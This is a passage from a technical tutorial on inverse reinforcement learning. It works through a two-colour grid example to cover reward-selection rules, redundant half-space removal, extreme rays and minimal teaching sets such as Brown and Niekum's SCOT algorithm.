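One repair is to make the inequalities strict. For every state s and every action b that is not among the demonstrator's optimal actions, require

w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) > 0.

If the demonstrator also shows ties between optimal actions, the constraints for tied actions remain equalities. If w satisfies these conditions, any policy that is optimal under w uses only actions that the demonstrator treats as optimal. Those actions are also optimal under the true weights, so the policy loss is zero. In the grid, the conditions become w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀, which exclude (0, −1) and keep (−1, −4).

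Linear-programming solvers need closed constraints, so an observer can replace "> 0" with "≥ 1" in each strict inequality. If w satisfies finitely many strict inequalities, some positive multiple of w makes every left-hand side at least 1. The replacement therefore excludes only the small multiples of each reward.

Strictness can exclude the true reward. If the true weights are (−1, −2.539), the detour and the shortcut are equally good. If the agent always takes the detour, an observer who treats the shortcut as non-optimal will rule out those weights. A learner that then follows the detour still loses nothing, but someone trying to identify the agent's reward will get it wrong.

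In an appendix, Kim and colleagues give a geometric version of the repair. They choose a reward from the relative interior of the consistent set, meaning its interior within the smallest flat space that contains it. If the demonstrator tosses a coin between the detour and the shortcut, the consistent set shrinks from a wedge to a ray. The ray has no interior in the plane, but it has a relative interior, which is every point on it except the endpoint at zero.

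Their lemma says that, for a reward r in the relative interior of the set of rewards that make the demonstrator optimal, the optimal occupancy measures are exactly those on the smallest face of the polytope that contains the demonstrator's point d_e. To prove this by contradiction, suppose a policy with occupancy measure y outside that face earns the same return as the demonstrator under r. Because y is outside the face, the set contains another reward r̄ under which the demonstrator earns strictly more than y. Since r is in the relative interior, we can move a short distance from r directly away from r̄ and stay in the set. But y earns more than the demonstrator under this new reward, which contradicts the demonstrator's optimality for every reward in the set.

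Every point on the smallest face is also optimal under the true reward, so the policy loss is zero. The same argument works for the projected polytope of feature counts. For linear rewards, the corrected proposition is that any w in the relative interior of the consistent set gives zero policy loss.

The theorem that Skalse and colleagues prove for optimal policies already has the strictness built in. Two rewards count as equivalent if there are numbers Ψ(s) such that the second reward satisfies

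R₂(s, a) + γ × expected Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under the first. This resembles the certificate of optimality, with Ψ in the place of v, except that it also fixes where equality holds. If the true weights lie inside the wedge, the equivalent rewards in the grid are the wedge without its edges.

Any weights inside the set are enough for a learner who plans exactly, but with approximate planning, their distance from the boundary also matters. The weights (−0.001, −1) lie inside the wedge, but under them the detour beats wandering by only 0.0059. A planner with an error of 0.01 could return the wandering policy, which would again lose 5.90 under (−1, −4).

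### Choosing one reward

An observer who has seen the full policy and only needs to act in the same environment could copy the policy without choosing a reward. She needs a reward to plan for a changed environment or under new constraints. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward from the set and use it as if it were the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest loss over the set is smallest. They must first bound the set, because otherwise rescaling the rewards could make the loss infinite. The resulting optimisation is computationally hard in general. On-average methods weight the rewards in the set and minimise the average loss.

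A selection rule can return a reward that satisfies every half-space inequality but lies on the boundary. A linear objective encourages this, because a linear function on a bounded polytope always has a maximum at a corner. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the return gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be worse. On the grid, with weights between −1 and 1, this rule gives (0, −1), the counterexample, when the baseline is the shortcut. When the baseline is endless wandering, it gives (−0.394, −1), on the other edge. In both cases the detour beats the chosen baseline by a large margin but ties with another policy. Kim and colleagues also propose a penalty that makes state-action pairs the demonstrators never used strictly worse, which pushes the reward away from such ties.

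#### The linear programme with a penalty

Ng and Russell's rule combines a preference for decisive rewards with a preference for small ones. For each state, it takes the gap between the demonstrated action and the best alternative, adds up these gaps, and subtracts a penalty:

maximise Σₛ min over b ≠ π(s) of [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, b)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

The reward must satisfy all the half-space inequalities, and no state's reward may exceed a fixed bound in absolute value. The penalty, weighted by λ, favours rewards that are zero in many states. Without the bound, scaling up the reward would always improve the score if λ were small enough.

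The rule assumes that an agent's mistakes lose it a lot of reward and that its reward function is simple. These are preferences about how to explain the demonstrations, which give no evidence for either assumption.

Maximising the sum of gaps does not guarantee a positive gap in every state. In the two-colour grid with a bound of 1, a λ below about 0.29 gives (−0.394, −1), where the detour and the shortcut tie. Making white cells worse widens the gap in four cells and narrows it only in the top-right one, so the solution has a gap of zero there and larger gaps elsewhere. A λ between about 0.29 and 0.53 gives (−0.313, −1), which lies inside the wedge. Above that range, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the solution is the zero vector.

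Ng and Russell suggested setting λ just below the value at which the reward becomes zero. This avoids ties in this grid, although they suggested it as a way to find a simple reward.

#### The maximum-margin rule

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm keeps a list of policies that it has already tried. At each round, it finds the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin:

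maximise t subject to w·(μ_E − μ(πⱼ)) ≥ t for every πⱼ on the list.

Here μ_E is the expert's vector of feature counts. The algorithm then computes an optimal policy for the new weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin falls below a chosen tolerance.

In this example, the expert takes the detour from the top-right cell, and the list starts with the shortcut. The difference vector is (2.2851, −0.9), and the best unit vector points the same way, at about (0.930, −0.366). These weights reward white cells, so the planner returns a policy that wanders endlessly. With the shortcut and the wandering policy both on the list, the largest margin is about 0.645, at weights of about (−0.109, −0.994). The detour is the only optimal policy for these weights, apart from choices in cells the agent never reaches. Once the algorithm adds the detour to the list, the margin drops to zero and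 the search stops.

The last weights before it stops lie inside the wedge, about 6 degrees from one edge and 15 from the other. On either edge, the expert would tie with a policy on the list, so the margin would be zero. More generally, when the expert's counts form a corner of the projected polytope, the rule avoids the boundary once the list includes the policy at the other end of each polytope edge that meets that corner.

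The rule's main assumption is about the units used to measure the features. The chosen weights are closer to the edge that comes from wandering because the difference vector for wandering is longer. Measuring a feature on another scale changes both the difference vectors and the limit on the length of w, so it can change which reward the rule selects.

If the expert randomises between the detour and the shortcut, no weights make the expert's policy strictly better than both. Once both are on the list, the margin is zero and the algorithm matches the expert with a mixture of the two policies. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to such mixtures.

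#### The posterior without noise

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on the demonstrations. The usual likelihood gives action a in state s a probability proportional to e^(αQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q-function for the candidate reward and α measures confidence in the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum take the limit as α goes to infinity. The likelihood of a candidate reward then goes to zero if, under that reward, some other action is better than a demonstrated one. For a full set of demonstrations, only rewards in the consistent set keep a positive likelihood.

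Within the set, the limit depends on ties. If the demonstrated action is one of k optimal actions, its probability is 1/k. With one demonstration from each of the grid's five non-exit cells, the likelihood is 1 for every reward inside the wedge and 1/2 on the edge through (−1, −2.539). At (0, −1), the five cells have 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3 optimal moves, so the likelihood is 1/432. At the zero vector, all four moves tie in every cell, so it is 1/1,024.

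The likelihood therefore penalises the boundary but doesn't distinguish between rewards inside the wedge, so the posterior there is the prior, cut off at the edges and rescaled. If the prior has a density, a random draw from the posterior lands on the boundary with probability zero, and the posterior mean lies inside. Picking the most probable reward is riskier, because if the prior density peaks at zero, as a bell curve centred there does, the posterior density keeps rising towards the tip of the wedge and there is no most probable reward to find.

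A prior with a density also fails when the demonstrator shows two tied actions. The consistent set is then a flat slice with no volume, so the prior gives it probability zero. To use Bayes' rule, an observer must either put prior probability on such slices or allow for some noise.

To minimise her average loss over the posterior, in the original environment or a new one, the observer only has to plan with the posterior mean reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any weighting of the rewards. A policy's loss under r is the best possible return under r minus the policy's own return. The average of the best possible return doesn't depend on which policy she chooses. The policy's own return is linear in r, so its average is the policy's return under the mean reward.

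The result then depends entirely on the prior, and even a uniform prior can favour some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli show that, when rewards are uniform on a cube, two deterministic policies can have different probabilities of being optimal. In the two-colour grid, if both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the policy that takes the detour is optimal with probability 4.9%. A policy that differs only in taking the shortcut from the top-right cell is optimal with probability 7.6%.

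With this prior, the posterior mean is about (−0.131, −0.667), so the grey cell is 5.1 times as bad as a white one. From the same evidence about the agent, the maximum-margin rule makes it 9.1 times as bad, and Ng and Russell's programme makes it 2.5 or 3.2 times as bad, depending on λ.

#### The centroid of the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias between policies by changing which rewards count as equally likely. They allow a separate reward for every state-action pair. They bound the optimal value V(s) and the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), rather than the rewards themselves. The size of the advantage is the value lost by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The bound on V includes a factor for each policy, chosen so that every deterministic policy gets the same volume of rewards. They then take the centroid, or average, of the rewards in the consistent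 set that meet these bounds.

The centroid has a short formula, and writing the reward in terms of V and the advantage shows where it comes from:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × expected V(s′) + advantage(s, a)

The allowed values of V are symmetric around zero, so the V terms average to zero. In each state the expert visits, the demonstrated action has an advantage of 0. Every other action has an advantage between −C and 0, where C is the bound, and its average advantage is −C/2. After rescaling and adding a constant, the centroid gives 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to the others. In an unvisited state, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be the best, so each gets 1/|A|.

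The centroid reward lies away from the boundary, because under it, departing from the expert in any visited state is strictly worse than following the expert. Lazzati and Metelli prove that any policy optimal for the centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the expert's true reward.

This result is for tasks that never end. In the grid, where the episode ends at the exit, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is optimal. If each demonstrated move earns 1 and every other move earns 0, an agent in the bottom-left cell gets a return of about 4.7 by stepping right and left forever, but only 1 by leaving. Using 0 for demonstrated moves and −1 for all others avoids the problem.

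The centroid is also easy to estimate, and the learner doesn't need to know the transitions. For a deterministic expert, the learner needs only one observation of each state the expert visits. If each of these n states appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, then ln(n/δ)/p trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. With six states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 48 trajectories.

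The formula achieves this by using very little information about the environment. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions and planned with the centroid reward computed from an expert's original behaviour. The agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited, even though those actions now moved it the other way. In the six-cell grid, the centroid reward would favour going down from the top-right cell without penalising the grey one. No weights on the two colours can express that reward, so an observer who believes the agent cares only about colour would have to average over the wedge instead.

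## Removing redundant half-spaces

Of the 15 non-trivial inequalities for the six-cell grid, 13 are redundant, which means that deleting them does not enlarge the wedge.

Redundant half-spaces do little harm to a learner who only wants to plan, but they inflate estimates of how many demonstrations a task needs. Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm adds demonstrations until together they produce every half-space on a list. On 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight binary features, it chose an average of 66.7 state-action pairs when the list included redundant half-spaces. With those removed, it chose 17.2 and ran about 13 times faster. The average policy loss was 0.001 in both cases, so the extra 50 or so pairs taught the learner almost nothing.

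### When the other inequalities imply one

Take a list of difference vectors x₁, …, xₙ and one more vector y. The inequality w·y ≥ 0 is redundant if every w that satisfies the inequalities for x₁, …, xₙ also satisfies it. There are infinitely many such w, so we can't check them one by one. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, replaces this check with a question about the vectors themselves:

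w·y ≥ 0 is redundant exactly when y = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ for some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0.

In the grid, for example, w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 is redundant because

w₀ − w₁ = (2.539w₀ − w₁) + 1.539(−w₀),

and both brackets on the right are non-negative for every w in the wedge. The same calculation with 2.439 in place of 1.539 disposes of 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

One direction of the proof works like this example. If y is a non-negative combination of the other vectors xᵢ, then w·y is the same combination of the numbers w·xᵢ, so w·y is non-negative whenever every w·xᵢ is.

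For the other direction, suppose y is not such a combination. The non-negative combinations of x₁, …, xₙ form a closed convex cone, so the cone has a point p nearest to y. Let w = p − y. Then w·p = 0, since otherwise we could get closer to y by rescaling p. Similarly, w·xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, since otherwise we could get closer by adding a little of xᵢ to p. But w·y = w·(p − w) = −|w|², which is negative. So w satisfies all the other inequalities but violates w·y ≥ 0, which is therefore not redundant.

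The proof also gives a reward that the observer would wrongly accept without the inequality. If she drops 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 from the grid's list, the nearest point to (2.539, −1) in the cone of the remaining vectors is about (1.77, −1.77). Subtracting (2.539, −1) from that point gives w = (−0.77, −0.77), which makes white and grey cells equally bad. The agent should take the shortcut under those weights, but no other inequality on the list rules the weights out.

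### One linear programme per inequality

Brown and Niekum begin by scaling every difference vector to length 1 and deleting zero vectors and duplicates. In the grid this step reduces 18 inequalities to four. They then go through the list once. For each remaining vector y, they solve a linear programme, which is equivalent to this one:

minimise w·y subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 0 for every other xᵢ still on the list.

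Since w = 0 satisfies the constraints, the minimum is never above 0. If the other inequalities imply w·y ≥ 0, the minimum is 0 and the algorithm deletes y. If they don't, some w that satisfies them makes w·y negative, and scaling up that w lowers the objective without limit. In *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities from a system*, Fukuda (2004) keeps the minimum finite by adding one constraint, which here is w·y ≥ −1. The minimum is then 0 for a redundant inequality and −1 for a needed one.

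The algorithm has to delete each redundant vector before it tests the next. If the list contains two copies of a vector, each makes the other redundant, so testing both against the full list and then deleting both would lose a half-space. One pass is enough because later deletions can only shrink the cone of the other remaining vectors, so a vector that was outside this cone when tested stays outside.

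A slightly different programme comes from Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*. Their learner does no planning and simply picks the action with the highest w·φ(s, a). Its difference vectors are therefore φ(s, a) − φ(s, b), but the geometry is the same. Their test is

minimise w·y subject to w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every other xᵢ still on the list.

If y = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ with no λ negative, then w·y is at least λ₁ + … + λₙ, which is positive because y is not zero. If no such combination exists, the minimum is again minus infinity. For w₀ − w₁ in the grid, with the vectors left unscaled, the minimum is 2.539, at the weights (−1, −3.539). This is the sum of the two coefficients in the combination above, 1 and 1.539. By linear-programming duality, the minimum always equals the largest possible sum of the λs. If the solver also returns the dual solution,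 that solution shows which inequalities imply the deleted one.

The two tests give the same answers when the consistent set has an interior, but only Brown and Niekum's also works when actions tie. If an agent demonstrates two equally good actions, the list contains some vector x and its opposite −x. No w satisfies both w·x ≥ 1 and −w·x ≥ 1, so the second programme has no feasible solution when it tests any other inequality. Bharti and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that some weights make every target action strictly best.

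### Cost and rounding errors

With m inequalities and k features, the simple method solves m linear programmes, each with k unknowns and up to m constraints (*Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques*, 2022). If Abbeel and Ng's 128 × 128 grid has four actions per cell, it gives 49,152 inequalities in 64 unknowns. *On Canonical Representations of Convex Polyhedra* (Avis, Fukuda and Picozzi, 2004) shows that an efficient algorithm for removing redundancy would also give one for linear programming, so we can't expect to avoid linear programming altogether.

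The individual programmes can be much smaller, though. *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák, 2014) describes an algorithm by Clarkson as the fastest practical method at the time. It tests each inequality only against those already found to be needed. If these imply the inequality, the algorithm deletes it, because the full list implies it too. Otherwise, the programme returns a w that satisfies the needed inequalities found so far but violates the one under test. The algorithm then follows a straight line from a point inside the consistent set towards w. The first boundary it meets belongs to a needed half-space that it hadn't yet found.

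In the grid, suppose the algorithm has kept only −w₀ ≥ 0 and tests w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. The weights (−1, 0) satisfy the first inequality and violate the second. Moving from the starting point (−1, −3) towards (−1, 0), the algorithm first meets a boundary at (−1, −2.539), where 2.539w₀ − w₁ = 0. It keeps the inequality 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, tests w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 again, and deletes the latter because it is now redundant. If s inequalities are needed, no linear programme has more than about s constraints, and the straight-line searches add work proportional to s × m × k. The method needs a starting point in the interior of the set. A teacher can use her own weights if they lie there, but an observer has to compute a point.

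Other shortcuts work in special cases. When every inequality involves at most two unknowns, as in the two-colour grid, Fukuda and Szedlák (2016), in *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality*, give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to m × k² × s log s. When there are few features, Fukuda also suggests finding the edges of the region defined by a handful of needed inequalities, then deleting every other inequality that holds along all of those edges. For example, the wedge's edges run through (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539), and w₀ − w₁ is positive at both points, so the inequality on w₀ − w₁ can be deleted.

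The test gives a clear answer in exact arithmetic, but numerical solvers accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints, so a redundant inequality can appear needed. The error grows with the sum of the λs, which can be large when the difference vectors nearly cancel. A needed half-space can also appear redundant if it cuts off only a thin sliver, because w·y then reaches −1 only for a very long w. A user who limits the length of w to keep the numbers manageable will see a minimum just below zero and has to decide whether to treat it as zero. A threshold too close to zero leaves redundant half-spaces on the list and inflates the count of demonstrations, while one too far below zero removes needed half-spaces, so the set includes rewards under which the policy is not optimal.

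Rounding can also affect the vectors before any solver runs. Twelve of the grid's inequalities have the same unit normal, (−1, 0). If a rounding error turns one of these normals into (−1, 10⁻¹²), the wedge hardly changes, but the other eleven inequalities become redundant. An algorithm that searches for demonstrations with exactly the perturbed normal would then accept one cell instead of several. Merging normals that agree to within a small tolerance avoids this.

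Another solution is to compute with exact fractions. If the transition probabilities, discount factor and features are fractions, the feature counts are too, because they solve linear equations with those coefficients. According to Fukuda's *Polyhedral computation FAQ*, his free library cddlib runs much faster in floating-point than in exact arithmetic, but the floating-point version may give a wrong answer. Exact arithmetic doesn't help with feature counts estimated from sampled trajectories, because the estimates already contain sampling error.

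### Extreme rays

The non-negative combinations of all the difference vectors form a cone K, which is distinct from the consistent set. Each w in the consistent set makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every vector in K. In the grid, K spans about 159 degrees, from (2.539, −1) through (0, −1) to (−1, 0), and the wedge of consistent weights spans about 21 degrees. The two angles add up to 180 degrees, so a narrower consistent set means a wider K.

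By Farkas' lemma, two lists of difference vectors have the same consistent set exactly when they generate the same cone K. If the consistent sets are equal, each list implies every inequality on the other, so each vector is a non-negative combination of vectors from the other list. We can therefore test whether a few demonstrations determine the consistent set by checking whether their difference vectors generate K.

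They do so only if they reach the edges of K. By the standard definition, which Bharti and colleagues use, a ray of K is extreme if any two nonzero vectors in K that add up to a vector on the ray both lie on the ray. The grid's K has two extreme rays, through (2.539, −1) and (−1, 0). The ray through (1, −1) is not extreme, because (1, −1) is the sum of (2.539, −1) and (−1.539, 0).

Their covering lemma applies when the consistent set has an interior and the list contains no zero vectors:

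A subset of the difference vectors generates K exactly when it contains at least one vector on every extreme ray of K.

Every extreme ray is necessary. Suppose a subset has no vector on the extreme ray through r. Then r is not a non-negative combination of the subset, because by the definition of an extreme ray every nonzero term would have to lie on that ray. By Farkas' lemma, some w therefore satisfies every inequality from the subset but has w·r < 0.

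To see that the extreme rays are sufficient, delete redundant vectors until none are left, and call the survivors x₁, …, xₛ. They still generate K. Suppose x₁ = y + z, where y and z are in K. Writing y and z as combinations of the survivors and collecting the x₁ terms on the left gives

(1 − c)x₁ = a non-negative combination of x₂, …, xₛ,

where c is the total coefficient of x₁ in y and z. If c were below 1, dividing by 1 − c would show that x₁ is redundant, which it isn't. So c is at least 1, and moving everything to one side gives a non-negative combination of the survivors that equals zero. But any w inside the consistent set has w·xᵢ > 0 for every i, so all the coefficients in that combination must be zero. Then y and z are multiples of x₁, and x₁ lies on an extreme ray. The deletion procedure therefore keeps exactly one vector for each extreme ray, whatever order it uses.

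The reduction can be large. In one example from Bharti and colleagues, a board has six slots, each either empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond with different numbers of edges. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The features are the slot number and the number of edges. The 15,624 non-empty boards, with five rejected slots each, give 78,120 inequalities, but K has only two extreme rays. One passes through (1, 0), which comes from choosing the right-hand one of two equal diamonds in neighbouring slots. The other passes through (−5, 1), which comes from choosing a diamond in slot 1 over one in slot 6 with one fewer edge. Together they require that moving one slot to the right have positive value and that an extra edge be worth more than five such moves.

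### How many half-spaces can remain

If there are two features and the consistent set has an interior, at most two half-spaces remain, however large the environment is. This is because K is a wedge of less than 180 degrees, which has two edges. If all the difference vectors point the same way, only one half-space remains.

With three features, there is no limit to how many half-spaces can remain. The vectors (cos(2πj/n), sin(2πj/n), 10), for j = 1 to n, are the corners of a regular polygon at height 10. No corner is a weighted average of the others, so every vector lies on its own extreme ray and all n half-spaces are needed. Bharti and colleagues use this construction to prove that finding the fewest demonstrations is hard. Their learner doesn't plan, but an ordinary Markov decision process with features φ(s, a) has the same difference vectors if γ = 0.

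Their "polygon tower" shows how the number of inequalities left after removing redundant ones can grow, even with only three features. State s, for s = 2 to n, contributes difference vectors in the directions (cos(2πa/s), sin(2πa/s), 1), where a runs over the n rejected actions. Two vectors have the same direction when their fractions a/s differ by a whole number. Every distinct direction is an extreme ray, so one inequality must be kept for each. At n = 6, 30 inequalities reduce to 12. At n = 44, the largest tower in their experiments, 1,892 reduce to 604. In general, the number left is limited only by the length of the original list, |S|(|A| − 1).

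### What ties do to the minimal list

The coin toss between the detour and the shortcut forced w₁ = 2.539w₀, which reduced the wedge to a ray. This equality adds the opposite vectors (2.539, −1) and (−2.539, 1) to the list, and K widens to a half-plane.

A half-plane has no extreme rays, because even a nonzero vector r on its boundary is the sum of 2r and −r, which both belong to K but point in opposite directions. The covering lemma no longer applies, and the minimal list is no longer unique. The list needs the pair of inequalities that forces the equality, plus one more to select the correct half of the line. On this line, −w₀ ≥ 0, w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 are equivalent, so any of them works. Avis and colleagues point out that a set without an interior has infinitely many descriptions with no redundant inequality.

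The order of deletion now matters because, as Fukuda and colleagues note, deleting one redundant inequality can make another necessary. In the grid, each of those three inequalities is redundant while the other two remain, but the third is necessary once two are deleted.

The order can even change how many inequalities remain. Suppose an agent demonstrates three equally good actions a, b and c in the same state, and their feature-count vectors do not lie on one line. Three inequalities are enough to force equality:

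Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b), Q(s, b) ≥ Q(s, c) and Q(s, c) ≥ Q(s, a).

But if the algorithm first deletes the two inequalities that compare b with c, it stops with four, which require a to tie with both b and c. None of the four is redundant, but the list is not the shortest possible.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm counts a half-space as covered only when a demonstration produces the same unit normal. This matching is correct when the consistent set has an interior, because each extreme ray has only one unit vector. With ties, the demonstrations it chooses still determine the consistent set exactly, but there can be more of them than necessary. In the coin-toss example, suppose deletion leaves −w₀ ≥ 0 as the third inequality. Showing both moves from the top-right cell is enough to determine the consistent set. The two moves force the equality, and comparing the move down with bumping into the wall gives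 about 0.486w₀ − 0.45w₁ ≥ 0, which selects the correct half of the line. But none of these inequalities has the unit normal (−1, 0), so the algorithm adds a third demonstration that the learner doesn't need.

Avis and colleagues restore uniqueness by handling the equalities separately. An inequality w·x ≥ 0 is a hidden equality if the full list also implies −w·x ≥ 0, which the same kind of linear programme can check. They then project the remaining normals onto the smallest flat space that contains the consistent set. In the coin-toss example, this space is the line through (−1, −2.539), and every remaining normal projects to a positive multiple of (−0.366, −0.930). After rescaling, the projected normals are all duplicates, so only one is kept. Software can do part of this automatically. In an example from lrslib's *Man page of redund|minrep*, the manual for a free redundancy-removal tool,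 the tool starts with seven rows and finds two redundant ones and one hidden equality.

Rounding errors matter more here than in a set with an interior. If rounding leaves the two vectors not quite opposite, the line becomes either a thin wedge or just the zero vector. The zero vector alone would suggest that no useful reward explains the agent's behaviour. An observer who knows that two actions tie should therefore enter the tie as an equation.

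With or without ties, an observer can check, without matching normals, whether a set of demonstrations is sufficient. For each inequality on the minimal list, she solves Brown and Niekum's linear programme with the demonstrations' difference vectors as the constraints. The demonstrations determine the consistent set if and only if every minimum is zero.

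## The fewest demonstrations that fix the set

An observer usually has to take demonstrations as they come, but a teacher who knows the weights can choose them. She can compute the optimal policy and look for a teaching set, which is a collection of demonstrations whose half-spaces intersect in exactly the consistent set. She wants the smallest one:

minimise |D| subject to: the half-spaces of D intersect in the consistent set of π.

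Here |D| is the number of state-action pairs, or of whole trajectories, in the collection D. Researchers call the smallest possible |D| the teaching dimension of the task.

Brown and Niekum first require only that a particular learner's policy loss be at most some ε. For ε = 0, they then aim to recover the consistent set exactly. Exact recovery suits any learner that picks a reward from the interior of the set, but some learners need less. Suppose the discount factor γ in the six-cell grid is 0.5, so that the detour is worth taking once grey is 1.375 times as bad as white. A learner sees the agent walk from the bottom-right cell along the bottom row to the exit, which implies only w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. If the learner starts with a uniform prior on weights between −1 and 1 and plans with the posterior mean, it uses the weights (−1/3, −2/3), which make grey twice as bad as white. It therefore takes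 the detour and loses nothing, although it never ruled out equal weights. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 2.539, so the same learner takes the shortcut.

### One path through the grid

At γ = 0.9, a single trajectory from the top-right cell is a teaching set. The agent neither takes the shortcut nor wanders endlessly among the white cells, which gives the two inequalities that define the wedge.

Brown and Niekum contrast this trajectory with a less informative one that passes through the bottom-middle cell but doesn't start in the top-right. From the bottom-middle cell, the agent can reach the exit by going left then up, or up through the grey cell then left. Both routes take two moves, so choosing the white one shows only that grey is no better than white, or w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0. Together with −w₀ ≥ 0, this leaves the 45-degree wedge, which still includes w₀ = w₁.

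From the top-right cell, the white route is two moves longer than the grey one. If an agent takes the white route, the learner can infer that the agent will accept two extra moves to avoid the grey cell. In general, a demonstration constrains the weights most when the agent rejects an alternative that was almost as good.

### Measuring progress by volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) presents an early teaching algorithm. It estimates how much of the weight space remains by drawing random weight vectors from a cube and counting the fraction that satisfy every half-space constraint from the demonstrations so far. It adds the trajectory that reduces this fraction most, and repeats until the fraction falls below a threshold. In the grid, with weights between −1 and 1, the path from the bottom-right cell leaves 12.5% of the square and the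 path from the top-right leaves 4.9%, so the algorithm chooses the path from the top-right.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on four navigation tasks with three features. To match the performance of a learner taught by the algorithm, a learner that saw optimal paths from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations in two tasks and about 8 times as many in the other two. The algorithm tended to start its paths near the point where two routes were about equally good.

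They also asked 80 people to teach these tasks, with 10 people for each combination of task and instructions. Without guidance, 5 of 40 people chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read a short explanation that a path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are also good options, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. In the task where grey ground took ten times as much energy to cross, the average remaining volume was 54% without the explanation and 30% with it, while the algorithm's demonstration left 0.06%. According to their table, this was the only task where the groups' volumes differed significantly at the 5% level.

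For a fixed number of demonstrations, the greedy choice removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best choice could remove. This guarantee is loose, since the greedy three demonstrations could leave 37% of the weights when the best three leave 1%. (The printed theorem applies the bound to the negative of the remaining volume, which would require the greedy choice to leave less volume than the best one.)

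A small volume doesn't guarantee a small policy loss either, so the right threshold differs from task to task. Brown and Niekum therefore stop the algorithm when no further demonstration reduces the estimated volume. With many features, it can stop too early. If the demonstrations so far leave one ten-millionth of the cube, a sample of a million weight vectors will probably contain none that fit. The estimate is then zero, so the algorithm stops even if important half-spaces are missing.

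Ties can make the true volume zero. Suppose there are three features, the teacher values features 1 and 2 equally, and she demonstrates choosing each one from the same state. This forces w₁ = w₂, so the remaining weights lie on a plane, which has no volume. The algorithm then computes zero uncertainty and stops, although the learner may know nothing about feature 3. The greedy rule favors such demonstrations because no others remove as much volume at once. Ties between actions with identical feature counts don't cause this problem, because the actions' difference vector is zero and rules out no weights.

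### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

A better stopping rule is to list the needed half-spaces and stop when the demonstrations have produced all of them. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), is named after the set cover problem, which is to choose the fewest subsets whose union contains every required element. Here the elements are half-spaces, and each demonstration supplies a subset of them.

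1. Compute the optimal policy from the known weights, and then its feature counts.
2. List the policy's half-spaces, scale their normals to length 1 and delete the redundant ones. Call the remaining list U.
3. Generate candidate trajectories by following the policy for a fixed number of steps from each possible starting state. If the policy or the transitions are random, generate several from each.
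4. For each candidate, compute the unit normals of the half-spaces that its state-action pairs produce.
5. Choose the candidate that produces the most normals in U that are still missing. Repeat until none are missing.

In the grid, U contains the normals (−1, 0) and (0.930, −0.366). The five possible starting cells give five candidate demonstrations. Only the one from the top-right cell produces both normals, so SCOT chooses it and stops.

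Brown and Niekum prove that the algorithm terminates, because demonstrating every optimal state-action pair would cover the whole list. The proof requires the candidates to include all the pairs that U needs. If the agent in the grid always started in the bottom-left cell, no candidate would produce (0.930, −0.366), and step 5 would repeat forever, even though the missing half-space is irrelevant for an agent with that start. A teacher should therefore first check that her candidates can cover the list.

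Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on the same 20 random 9 × 9 grids used to show the drawback of keeping redundant half-spaces. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A Bayesian learner then found the most likely reward and planned with it.

| Method | Average pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
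| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

The volume method uses fewer demonstrations because it stops before it has taught the task. With more samples it stops later, but even with ten million samples and almost three hours of computation, the learner's policy loss is 0.555.

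As a random baseline for SCOT, Brown and Niekum drew 20 pairs from the optimal policy. The average of 17.70 pairs is about what we would expect after removing duplicates. These pairs reduced policy loss to 0.015, so most of SCOT's advantage over the volume method on this measure comes from showing more pairs. Careful selection matters more for choosing the right action in every state. With about the same number of pairs, the learner chose a wrong action in 10.1% of states after random demonstrations and in 0.7% after SCOT's.

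Another test, on 6 × 6 grids, used a deterministic teacher to remove ties and let each demonstration run for six steps. The number of demonstrations SCOT chose kept growing with the number of features. The volume method's number levelled off and was consistently too low from about ten features onwards.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

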